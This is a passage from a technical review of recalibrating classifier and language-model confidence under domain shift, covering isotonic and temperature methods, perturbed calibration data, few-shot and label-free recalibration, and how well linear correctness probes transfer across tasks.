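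A recalibration map can reduce the harm from an unstable feature in a score, but it cannot remove the feature. Wald and colleagues fit isotonic regression to minimize the squared error on the worst domain instead of the pooled error. They also retrained a classifier's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration on each domain. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region was 32.6% originally, 33.1% with pooled isotonic regression, 37.2% with the worst-domain version and 44.2% with the penalty. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, the two isotonic methods tied at 71.2%, up from 66.7%, and the penalty gave 75.8%. These figures measure accuracy, so they are more direct evidence for the claim about stable features than for the transfer of calibration.

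### Targets outside the mixture

A recalibration map that is calibrated on each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them, because its calibration gap at each score is a weighted average of the domains' gaps, which are all zero. A map fitted on pooled data has this property only for mixtures with the same proportions as the pool. When the target is not a mixture of the fitted domains, results depend on where it lies relative to them, as experiments by Gong and colleagues show.

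When the picture styles are ordered by realism, the pooled temperature was closest to the one fitted on target labels for styles in the middle. For art on Office-Home, it lowered ECE from 9.3% to 4.2%. For photographs, at the realistic end, it raised ECE from 4.9% to 7.5% on Office-Home and from 11.8% to 13.4% on DomainNet. The worst case was a classifier trained on product pictures, with a temperature fitted on art and clip art. Its ECE on photographs rose from 4.6% to 10.8%. Choosing temperatures by cluster reduced this to 8.7%, and choosing them by regression reduced it to 8.1%, both still much worse than no recalibration.

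Clip art was also outside the pool, but at the harder end, and the pooled temperature lowered its ECE from 14.7% to 10.0%. This is probably because, as in transfer from a single source, a correction too weak for a hard target still helps, while one too strong for an easy target can make calibration worse. If a developer cannot pool domains both easier and harder than the target, the risk is therefore greatest when the target is easier than the pool.

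For language models, whether a new task lies inside the mixture of domains used to fit the calibrator depends on how the developer describes the questions. Afrin and Shihab found that a new task almost never lies inside the mixture when questions are described by their wording. Descriptions that recur across tasks give more overlap between the new task and the mixture.

### Groups that recur across language tasks

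*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied multicalibration to language models, grouping prompts both by clustering them by meaning and by asking a model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involves mathematics or is ambiguous. Unlike a cluster of medical questions, a group of ambiguous prompts can be useful for a new subject, because ambiguous questions occur in most subjects.

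Fedorova and colleagues extended this idea to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A second model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or treats several answers as plausible. Grouping by these answers reveals calibration errors that grouping by topic misses. Among computer-security questions with a topic-corrected confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was 50% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 91% otherwise.

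On four question-answering benchmarks, adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm had no information about topics. On MMLU, the squared calibration error of the worst topic was 0.061 with a single map for all questions, 0.029 with reasoning groups and 0.031 with topic groups. On PopQA, reasoning groups reduced this error to 0.192, which was less than half that of a single map but about twice that of topic groups.

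The fitting data contained all these topics, so the result shows that errors follow similar patterns across subjects but doesn't show that the correction works on an unseen one. Fedorova and colleagues did test each predictor on the other benchmarks, and report that predictors with reasoning groups transferred well, though every predictor did best on the benchmark it was fitted on. All four benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers, and one model answered all of them. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor fitted on trivia may perform poorly on political discussion.

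## Fitting the calibrator on perturbed data

A developer with labelled data from only one domain can create artificial shifts by corrupting the labelled examples, instead of pooling several real domains. Tomani and colleagues proposed this method for image classifiers in 2020, and it requires no data from the target domain. A network makes more mistakes on corrupted images, so a recalibration map fitted on them allows for lower accuracy before any real shift occurs.

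*PseudoCal* (2023) explains how corrupting the data affects temperature scaling. Log loss is smaller at a low temperature for correct predictions and at a high one for wrong predictions. Corruption turns some correct predictions into wrong ones, which raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence.

### Choosing the noise and fitting the map

Tomani and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to every pixel and use the network's accuracy to decide how much.

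1. Measure accuracy on the clean validation images. Chance accuracy is 1/C for C classes.
2. Choose ten evenly spaced accuracies, from chance up to the clean value.
3. For each one, search for the noise variance that brings the network to that accuracy.
4. Pool the ten resulting copies of the validation set, keeping the original labels.
5. Fit a temperature, an isotonic regression or any other map on the pool.

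For a ten-class network with a clean accuracy of 91%, the chosen accuracies are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%, and they average 50.5%. The map therefore has to work for everything from clean images to unrecognizable ones.

Whether one map can calibrate both clean and noisy images depends on how noise changes the raw score. Suppose half the images are clean, with a score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95%, and half are noisy, with a score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 55%. Isotonic regression can leave 0.95 unchanged and lower 0.80 to 0.55. With two classes, the best single temperature is about 1.5, which makes the clean scores too low, at 0.87, and leaves the noisy ones too high, at 0.71. If the noisy images also had a score of 0.95, even isotonic regression would have to give every image the average accuracy, 0.75.

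### Results on distorted and clean images

Tomani and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test distortions included rotation and shearing for CIFAR-10, and blur and fog for ImageNet. The average ECE over the 11 networks was 0.153 for the raw scores. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.106 when fitted on clean images and to 0.074 when fitted on noisy ones. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.152 and 0.060, respectively.

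Noise improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks and temperature scaling for nine. The worst case was VGG19, an older ImageNet network, where the noise raised the ECE of temperature scaling from 0.045 to 0.093.

On unshifted data (clean ImageNet images), fitting the temperature on noise left ECE about as high as it was without recalibration. Isotonic regression fitted on noise did about as well as when fitted on clean images, as the example above would suggest. But its multi-class version can change the predicted class, and it substantially lowered accuracy when the validation set was small.

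The main test favoured the method because its images, like the fitting data, ranged from undistorted to severely distorted, whereas a real target may be only slightly harder than the source. ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against new backgrounds, provides better evidence of transfer. Fitting on noise lowered ECE there for every map, though for only one network.

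The choice of noise mattered too. For one CIFAR-10 network, replacing the Gaussian noise with four more realistic distortions, such as blur and spatter, raised the ECE of isotonic regression from 0.049 to 0.127. Tomani and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise represents a generic shift. Gaussian noise may also have worked better because it was the only noise they tuned to cover the whole range of accuracy.

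### A separate temperature for each level of shift

A pooled map has to compromise between mild and severe shifts. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by fitting a separate temperature to each of six calibration sets, one clean and five with increasing pixelation. For a batch of unlabelled target images, the method uses the temperature from the calibration set on which the network's mean confidence is closest to its mean confidence on the batch. About 100 target images are enough to choose the temperature. Every image in the batch gets the same temperature, even if some are much harder than others.

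On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 16.1%. Pooling the six sets gave 15.9%, and choosing among them gave 10.7%. On new photographs collected to resemble the original ImageNet, choosing a level lowered ECE only from 4.8% to 4.4%.

Across the 12 transfers between picture styles in Office-Home, however, choosing a level raised average ECE from 13.9% to 14.3%, while pooling lowered it to 12.5%. In four of these transfers, including art to clip art, where ECE was 28.1%, choosing a level gave the same result as ordinary temperature scaling, which suggests that the method had chosen the clean set. Mean confidence can identify the level of a shift only if it falls as accuracy falls. Salvador and colleagues had trained these networks to represent source and target images similarly, which may have kept confidence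 high on images the networks got wrong.

### Consistent confidence across styles

Random noise makes an image harder to recognize but does not turn a photograph into a drawing. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, vary the style directly. They use the fact that, in the early layers of an image network, each channel's mean and standard deviation mostly reflect style, while what remains after normalizing by them mostly reflects content.

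The method takes two validation images of the same class and recombines them inside the network. One combination has the content of the original image and the style of the other, and another has the original style and the other image's content. It then chooses the temperature T that minimizes

log loss + λ₁ · KL(p_T ‖ p_style) + λ₂ · KL(p_T ‖ p_content).

Here p_T is the temperature-scaled prediction for the original image, p_style and p_content are the predictions after changing its style or content, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a change of style leads the network to favour a different class, the penalty pushes the temperature up. This approach was motivated by the observation that networks were most overconfident on images whose predictions varied most under such changes. The method requires access to the network's internal features and labelled source domains with different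 styles to borrow.

Choi and colleagues compared this method with temperature scaling fitted on noisy images, following Tomani and colleagues. They trained and calibrated on three domains and tested on a fourth. The table gives the ECE on the fourth domain, in per cent. PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles, Digits-DG has four sets of digit images, and VLCS has five kinds of object from four image collections.

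| Target | Raw scores | Temperature, clean source | Temperature, noisy source | Consistency-guided | Temperature, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, average | 9.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| PACS, sketches | 14.6 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| PACS, photographs | 1.3 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Office-Home, average | 10.5 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Digits-DG, average | 12.6 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
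| VLCS, average | 16.9 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 8.7 |

Fitting on target labels does not always give the lowest ECE, because the fit minimizes log loss. Among the methods that use no target data, consistency-guided scaling had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets, but part of its gain did not depend on separating style from content. A simpler penalty on differences in confidence between two images of the same class lowered the PACS average to 6.3%.

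Both methods made calibration much worse on photographs. Choi and colleagues point out that the network was first trained on ImageNet, so its training data already included photographs. The raw scores needed almost no correction, but both methods lowered them.

### When an artificial shift can replace a real one

A recalibration map fitted on perturbed data, like any other, works on the target only if predictions with the same score are about as accurate on the target as on the data used to fit the map. The argument that perturbing the data achieves this depends on four premises.

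1. *The perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged.* A blurred cat is still a cat. If the answer did change, the old label would count correct predictions as errors and the map would lower confidence too far.
2. *The target is harder than the clean source.* The photographs in PACS violate this premise.
3. *Confidence responds to the real shift as it does to the perturbation.* In the example with isotonic regression, the map lowers 0.80 to 0.55 and leaves 0.95 alone. If target answers scored 0.80 are right 80% of the time, the corrected score is 25 points too low. If those scored 0.95 are right only 55% of the time, the map does not correct them at all.
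4. *The perturbed data have a suitable mix of severities.* This matters when mild and severe perturbations produce the same scores, because the map then outputs their average accuracy.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, provide indirect evidence on the third premise. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and photographs from other places. They note that random perturbations can help only as far as they capture the real shift, but they did not test the method of Tomani and colleagues. They added images of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the clean calibration set. The textures numbered about 10% of the calibration images, and each was labelled with equal probability for every class.

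For single networks, this addition improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. With it in place, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference between ordinary temperature scaling and methods designed for shifted data. The textures helped whether or not they resembled the task's images, but on several tasks they worsened calibration on unshifted data.

These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from lowering confidence in general, and the artificial data need not resemble the real shift. A texture with a uniform label penalizes any confident prediction, so it raises the fitted temperature whatever the target is. The results for ensembles fit this explanation. Ensembles average the predictions of several networks, which already tends to lower confidence, and adding textures often made them worse on both shifted and unshifted data. If this explanation is right,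 artificial data are useful when a developer expects overconfidence on the target, but the developer cannot use them to determine how large the correction should be.

### Perturbing text

For a language model, a perturbation could be a spelling mistake, a paraphrase, a translation into another language and back, an irrelevant passage in the prompt, or a math problem rewritten with larger numbers. Preserving the correct answer is harder than with images, because deleting the word "not" can reverse the answer and new numbers require a new solution.

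Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, show that the choice of edit can greatly affect calibration error. They used edits to produce a confidence score, not to fit a calibrator. The score was the share of edited versions of a question to which a model gave its most common answer. Across three small models and three benchmarks, average ECE was 25.2% with repeated sampling of the original question, 21.2% with random deletion of words, and 47.1% with paraphrases written by a language model. Paraphrasing had its worst results on school mathematics, where a small change of wording can alter the problem.

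Even edits that preserve the answer don't simulate a change of subject well. Misspelling a history question doesn't change the fact needed to answer it, and if the misspelling causes a mistake, it may also lower the model's confidence. But a chemistry question in perfect English may depend on a fact that the model has wrong, and nothing in the wording would lower its confidence. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence stayed close to 1 on GSMHard although its accuracy fell sharply. A calibration map fitted on misspelled questions, where confidence and accuracy fall together, would leave such scores too high.

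Little work from 2025 or 2026 fits a recalibration map on perturbed text, and none of it tests such a map on a new subject. The closest experiment is in Khan and Misri's *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026). Their model, Laya, reads a text and assigns a probability to each option in a list. They altered the text in six ways, including typing errors, truncation and removal of emotional tone. Putting everything in capital letters lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised ECE, averaged over question types, from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the clean text reduced the ECE on the capitalized text to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116.

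This shows that perturbed data help when the target has the same perturbation, which is the easiest case. Khan and Misri also fitted temperatures on unaltered text for 33 versions of the model. The temperatures lowered ECE for 31 versions on randomly held-out examples, but for only 21 when a whole dataset was held out. They transferred less reliably to a new dataset than to new examples from familiar datasets, even though the same language model had written all the texts.

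Other recent studies use artificial data to train a confidence estimate instead of fitting a map to existing scores. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) takes questions from an existing dataset, generates answers and confidence values without using the correct answers, and trains a language model on the results. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer from retrieved documents. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer raised ECE by about a third for two models, while their stated confidence hardly changed. Such passages create confident errors, which misspellings may not. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples with misleading or irrelevant passages improved ECE by 10.9% in-domain and 8.0% on other benchmarks. But the other benchmarks also used retrieved passages, so they had the same type of noise as the training data even though the questions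 were different.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, perturb scores and labels instead of text. Their calibrator is a small network that reads a language model's confidence and past mistakes on the labelled examples in a prompt. During training, they randomly rescale the model's confidence and replace some true labels with labels drawn from a sharpened or flattened version of the model's own predictions. This can simulate a nearly calibrated model or a confidently wrong one on any subject, whereas artificial mixtures of real domains contain only errors the model actually makes.

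The gain from these perturbations was small. On eight new tasks, average ECE was 18.1% for the raw scores, 5.7% for the calibrator trained without perturbations and 5.4% for the one trained with them. Training with perturbations but on half as many real datasets gave 5.8%, so the additional real datasets helped at least as much as the perturbations.

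## Inferring a new domain's recalibration map from a few examples

A developer might be able to estimate how large a correction a particular new domain needs from a few of its questions, but not from perturbed data. For example, if a user's first queries are all about abstract algebra, and the model is known to be overconfident in algebra, the developer can lower the model's confidence scores for the rest of the session. Several methods automate this inference, and most need no labelled answers from the new domain.

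### Errors that cancel in the average

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) measured the calibration of the open model LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. ECE was lower for all subjects combined than for most subjects individually, because overconfidence in some cancelled underconfidence in others. In one combination of five subjects, the overall ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for virology, the worst of the five, was 250% higher.

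The history and chemistry example has the same pattern, with an ECE of zero on the even mix but 0.10 within each subject. The ECE of a mixture cannot exceed the average ECE of its parts and can be far lower. A low overall ECE is therefore weak evidence that the model is well calibrated for a user who asks about only one subject.

Sampling noise exaggerates the contrast because chance differences between accuracy and confidence raise the measured ECE of small groups. If a perfectly calibrated model got 70% of questions right at every score, its measured ECE on 100 questions in ten equal bins would still average about 0.11. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make the MMLU curves jagged, but found the same pattern with larger samples on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

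### Predicting a curve from 20 unlabelled questions

To correct each slice separately, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller language model, LLaMA-7B, to read k questions and predict how accurate the larger model is at each level of confidence. They built its training examples from labelled subjects.

1. Choose a few subjects at random and mix them in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
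2. Compute the larger model's precision curve on this mixture. For each confidence threshold, the curve gives the share of answers above the threshold that are correct.
3. Show the smaller model k questions from the mixture, without their labels, and train it to predict the curve at ten thresholds.

Mixing subjects produced 20,000 training slices. The training loss is the squared error of the predicted precision, multiplied by five when the prediction is too high, because overestimates lead a system to accept answers it should hold back. One test was to choose a threshold above which 90% of answers are correct. The threshold met this target on 85% of test slices with the asymmetric loss and 68% with a symmetric one.

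Subtracting the predicted numbers of correct answers at adjacent thresholds turns a precision curve into a recalibration map. Suppose 60 answers in a slice have scores above 0.7, with a predicted precision of 0.80, and 40 have scores above 0.8, with a predicted precision of 0.90. That gives 48 predicted correct answers above 0.7 and 36 above 0.8. The difference is 12 correct answers among the 20 between the thresholds, so their corrected score is 12/20 = 0.60. This step uses the model's scores on the slice but no labels.

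The table gives average ECE with k = 20. PaLM2-Large is a Google model from 2023.

| Correction | MMLU, PaLM2-Large | MMLU, LLaMA-65B | XNLI, unseen domains, PaLM2-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| One temperature for all domains | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| One precision curve for all domains | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.052 |
| Temperature from the 20 questions with labels | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
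| Curve predicted from the 20 questions without labels | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| The slice's true curve | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The predicted curve did best among the methods a developer could use, but was far from the true curve. On MMLU, it removed about a fifth of the avoidable error for PaLM2-Large and somewhat over a third for LLaMA-65B. The comparison with labelled questions makes it look better than it is, because Li and colleagues chose the temperature for that comparison by minimizing ECE on only 20 answers, which is a very noisy criterion. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, where the raw scores were much worse, 16 labels were enough for the best temperature.

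The MMLU results are also weak evidence of transfer to new domains. The test slices were new mixtures of subjects that the smaller model had seen in training, so it needed only to identify the subject and apply what it had learned about the larger model's performance on it. Reducing k from 20 to 5 lowered the success rate for the 90% target only from 85% to 81%, which fits this explanation, since five questions are usually enough to identify the subject.

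The only test on unseen domains used XNLI, which has 150 domains, each pairing one of ten genres with one of 15 languages. Li and colleagues held out ten of these domains, so every genre still appeared in training in at least five languages. Most of the improvement in ECE on the unseen domains came from replacing the temperature with a single fixed curve. Predicting the curve from the 20 questions instead lowered ECE only from 0.052 to 0.049. The questions helped more with choosing thresholds. The predicted curve reached the 90% target on 74% of unseen slices, compared with 63% for the fixed curve, but accepted slightly fewer correct answers.

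### Predicting a temperature for an unseen task

A temperature is easier to predict than a curve. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network h that takes a language model's internal features φ(x) for a prompt x and outputs a positive number. The temperature for a new task is the average over N unlabelled prompts:

T = (1/N) Σ_i h(φ(x_i)).

The network trains on many labelled tasks and learns to output averages that give each task a low log loss, with a mild penalty on extreme temperatures. Unlike Yu and colleagues' regression, it doesn't need separately fitted temperatures to learn from. Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per task worked slightly better than one per prompt.

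The method was tested on each MMLU subject after training on the other 56. For LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, average ECE was 0.260 for the raw scores, 0.119 with one temperature pooled over the other subjects, 0.078 with the predicted temperature, and 0.062 with a temperature fitted on the target's labels. The predicted temperature closed about 70% of the gap between the pooled temperature and the one fitted on target labels, and it improved on the raw scores in all 57 subjects. Ordinary temperature scaling did worse than the predicted temperature when it had fewer than about 30 target labels.

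This is a stricter test than new mixtures of old subjects, but MMLU includes both high-school and college versions of several subjects, so a held-out subject often has a similar one in training. The predicted temperature's advantage over the pooled one shrank when the tasks had less in common. On 23 tasks from BIG-bench, which is more varied, the two were equally good within the noise for LLaMA-2-Chat. For FLAN-T5-XL, the predicted temperature gave a lower ECE on 20 of the 23 tasks. On six sets of questions with free-form answers, where the score was the probability the model gave that its own answer was correct, ECE was 0.127 for the raw scores, 0.071 with pooling, 0.065 with the prediction and 0.029 with target labels.

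Shen and colleagues also prove that the error from averaging over only N prompts shrinks at least as fast as about √(log N / N). This bound covers only the noise in the average, so the average can still be wrong however many prompts are used. If the network predicts 1.5 on average for a legal task that needs a temperature of 3, adding prompts will only bring the estimate closer to 1.5. Training the network on more tasks is more likely to help. In the MMLU test, ECE fell sharply between five and ten training tasks and more gradually after that.

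### Using the labelled examples in a prompt

Prompts for classification often contain a few labelled examples, which can also show how well calibrated the model is on the task. Because a language model reads a prompt in order, a developer can record the probabilities it gives to each example's possible labels before it reaches the correct one. Dhar and colleagues' calibrator uses this record and no description of the subject. For each example, it receives five numbers: the probabilities of the two most likely labels, whether the previous prediction was right, the probability given to the previous example's correct label, and the squared error of that probability.

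Dhar and colleagues trained the calibrator on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the small model Phi-4-mini had an average ECE of 25.7% with raw scores, 9.1% with a temperature fitted to the examples, and 7.2% with the calibrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on four of the tasks with only five to eight examples per prompt, had average ECEs of 12.2%, 6.7% and 4.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from having labels at all, and the trained calibrator made better use of them than the fitted temperature did.

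Adding text embeddings to the calibrator's inputs raised its ECE on new tasks from 5.4% to 8.5%, apparently because it memorized features of its training domains. Methods that take the question text as input run the same risk when they have few training domains. The calibrator handles only classification, and it can slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. On a set of Amazon reviews, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 4.9% to 5.4%.

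*BUDDY* (2026) combines a small target dataset with a large corpus from another distribution. It fits an ensemble of calibrators on the corpus, adds a separate temperature for each group of inputs, and then adapts the result by giving more weight to examples that a domain classifier scores as similar to the target. The paper reports consistent improvements on multiple-choice and open-ended questions with few target examples. The method assumes that the corpus and target share a task and overlap, so it is better suited to transfer between hospitals than from mathematics to law.

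### Stand-ins for correctness labels

A developer can also fit an ordinary recalibration map on the target domain by replacing the missing labels with a proxy that tends to correlate with correctness.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions from a probe, a trained estimator of correctness that draws on more than the confidence score. Its method, Probe-Anchored Isotonic Calibration (PAIC), has three steps.

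1. Train the probe on labelled source answers.
2. Run it on unlabelled target answers.
3. Fit an isotonic regression that predicts the probe's output from the confidence score.

The deployed system then needs only the score and the fitted map, which helps when the probe is too slow to run on every answer or needs internal states that a hosted model does not expose.

PAIC can work with an inaccurate probe as long as its errors average out at each score. For a probe output G, let b(s) = E[G − Y | S = s] be its average error on answers scored s. Dey and colleagues prove that the map's squared error exceeds that of the best nondecreasing map by at most

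(‖b‖ + √u)²,

where ‖b‖ is the root mean square of b over target scores and u is the error from fitting the map on limited data. In a simulation, they compared three probes with the same mean squared error, 0.0064, relative to the true chances of a correct answer. Two had errors that cancelled at each score, and their maps came within 0.0001 of the best possible. The third was 8 percentage points off everywhere, and its map kept the full excess of 0.0064 however many target prompts it had.

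With 500 labelled source prompts and 500 unlabelled target prompts, PAIC had a squared error 4.9% to 16.4% lower than isotonic regression fitted to the source labels. The tests changed the difficulty, task or subject and used two 3-billion-parameter models. The probe's own predictions had even lower error in all six settings, because a recalibration map must give the same output to any two answers with the same score.

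In a separate test on harder mathematics problems, fitting PAIC on 777 unlabelled target prompts lowered Llama's squared error by 0.0055 relative to the source isotonic map but raised Qwen's by 0.0008. It also lowered Qwen's highest score slightly, from 0.900015 to 0.899516, which was enough to make a system with an acceptance threshold of 0.9 go from accepting 73% of answers to accepting none.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* replaces the correctness label with whether two sampled answers to the same question agree. One pair provides little information about its question, but averaging over many questions with similar confidence scores gives a usable estimate. If the first answer scores about 0.9 on 100 questions, and a second answer agrees with it on 70 of them, the fitted map turns 0.9 into about 0.7. Once the map is fitted, the system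 needs only one answer per question.

Across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, this lowered the average ECE from 0.197 for token probabilities to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a version that trained its own score and map on correctness labels. The calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, which is realistic for a new domain because the method needs only unlabelled questions (400 here). When the calibration questions came from another language or dataset, the best version of the method had an average ECE of 0.110, against 0.175 for token probabilities, so it is worth collecting questions from the target itself.

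The map is calibrated to agreement, so its error in predicting correctness also depends on how closely agreement matches correctness. Agreement among 100 samples, used directly as a confidence score, matched correctness much better on mathematics (ECE 0.037) than on question answering (ECE 0.144).

Post-training often makes a language model overconfident, so its pre-trained version can serve as a reference for recalibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a post-trained model's confidence on unlabelled questions to match that of its pre-trained version, making an allowance for questions on which the two disagree. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, ECE fell from 21.8% to 3.9%. A follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment* (2026), reports ECE more than 30% below strong baselines. The approach fails if the pre-trained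 model is miscalibrated on the target domain. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* found that confidence derived from pre-trained models was poorly calibrated in its tests.

### Whether the inputs reveal accuracy

All the label-free methods assume that something observable without labels indicates how accurate the model is on the new domain. This signal may be the subject, the model's internal features, a probe's output or agreement between answers. Unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption, since two domains can look identical without labels and still differ in accuracy. Dey and colleagues show that if the true accuracy at a score could be √δ above or below the probe's average output, no map of the score can guarantee an excess squared error below δ. An uncertainty of 10 percentage points in either direction therefore allows an excess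 of 0.01.

The assumption is most plausible for subjects like those in the training data. If a network has learned from labelled examples that a model is overconfident in algebra, it can apply this to new algebra questions. If the questions are about the tax law of a country absent from its training data, the network has to estimate the model's accuracy from their wording.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift on which several of these indicators failed. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from MedXpertQA, which has specialist questions with ten options each. Its accuracy was 72.2% on MedQA and 14.8% on MedXpertQA. The model's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest answer probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.781 on MedQA but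 0.506 on MedXpertQA, where it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Other confidence scores did no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, the AUROC was 0.522 for agreement among five samples and about 0.39 for stated confidence and three scores based on token probabilities. She and colleagues attribute the low AUROC for agreement to the model repeating the same wrong answer. A map fitted to agreement would give such answers high confidence. The values below 0.5 may be due to chance, because only about 30 of the 200 answers were correct. Even with all 500 questions, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04.

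They then tried to correct the scores by reversing them, reweighting them with density ratios, transforming their ranks, and combining these methods. The rank transformation drew on a method that guesses correctness labels (pseudo-labels) from the order of the scores, assuming that a shift changes the order less than the scores themselves. The best AUROC after correction was 0.507.

Part of this failure was inevitable, since no strictly increasing map can change AUROC. Giving every specialist answer a confidence of 0.148 would still repair calibration, but finding that number without labels would require a clue to the domain's overall accuracy. A method that uses the question text might get such a clue from the ten options and specialist vocabulary, but She and colleagues did not test one.

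The pattern was less uniform in five larger models that stated their confidence. For Qwen3.7-Plus, AUROC fell from 0.869 on MedQA to 0.614 on MedXpertQA, and two other models had similarly large drops. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 already had AUROCs of only 0.542 and 0.461 on MedQA, so a change of domain cannot explain their poor ranking.

Labelled target answers can show whether an inferred map has helped. Dey and colleagues propose a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1. After each labelled prompt, it multiplies the stake by a factor above 1 if the new scores had a lower squared error than the old ones, and by a factor below 1 if their error was higher. When there is only one candidate set of new scores, the developer adopts it if the final stake is at least 20. This rule keeps the chance of adopting scores that are no better than the old ones to at most 5%.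 In 47,400 replays of real data, the test adopted an improvement 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a standard alternative. Most of the scores it adopted came directly from a probe or a similar predictor, not from a recalibration map.

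## Learned confidence estimators on new tasks

Unlike a recalibration map, a learned estimator can separate two answers with the same confidence score, because it reads the text of the question and answer, or the language model's hidden states, which are the thousands of numbers the model computes at each token. The simplest version is a linear probe, a logistic regression on a hidden state h:

confidence = σ(θ · h + b).

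The weights θ, called the probe's direction, determine how the probe ranks the answers. The constant b shifts the log-odds of every score by the same amount, so it affects calibration but not ranking.

A probe can therefore fail on a new task in two ways. If its direction still separates right answers from wrong ones but the model is right less often, the probe ranks answers well but is overconfident. A recalibration map fitted on some target labels can correct the overconfidence. If the direction no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, recalibration cannot restore the ranking. Suppose the first coordinate of h indicates correctness on history questions and the second indicates it on chemistry questions. A history probe with θ = (1, 0) then has an AUROC of 0.5 on chemistry if the coordinates are independent. This loss of separation also limits PAIC, which uses a probe's predictions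 in place of target labels.

### Different directions for different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and school mathematics, and tested each probe on all seven. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but AUROC fell a lot in most other transfers. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was mostly below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 between the probes for two of the factual sets. Similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well AUROC held up, so it accounts for about a third of the variation.

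The word "orthogonal" overstates this. Two random directions in these 3,584-dimensional hidden states typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so 0.3 is much larger than expected by chance. The angle also ignores correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates always have equal values, θ = (1, 0) and θ = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each answer gets the same score from both. The same problem affects a second test, in which a penalty set most weights to zero and most pairs of probes then shared less than 15% of their remaining coordinates. Which of two correlated coordinates remains after such a penalty can be almost arbitrary, so the drop in AUROC is firmer evidence than either the angle or the overlap.

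Probes trained on six datasets together did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and a more complex estimator with 16 small networks was no better than a linear one. Even the best weighted sum of the six other datasets' individual probes, with weights chosen using labels from the seventh, did worse than the seventh's own probe.

Yet a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and so did a simple sum of the separate probes' weights. One direction can apparently work for many tasks if the training data includes labels from each. This seems inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that the tasks' geometries are "irreconcilable", and it suggests that probes transfer poorly because they lack data from the target task.

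Azizian and colleagues also looked for a threshold for accepting answers on an unseen task, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong ones. The unadjusted probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of right ones. A conformal threshold lowered the average for wrong answers to 25%, though in a fifth of cases the rate was 47% or more. A more cautious version designed for several tasks accepted 9% of wrong answers, but only 24% of right ones.

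### Performance as the shift grows

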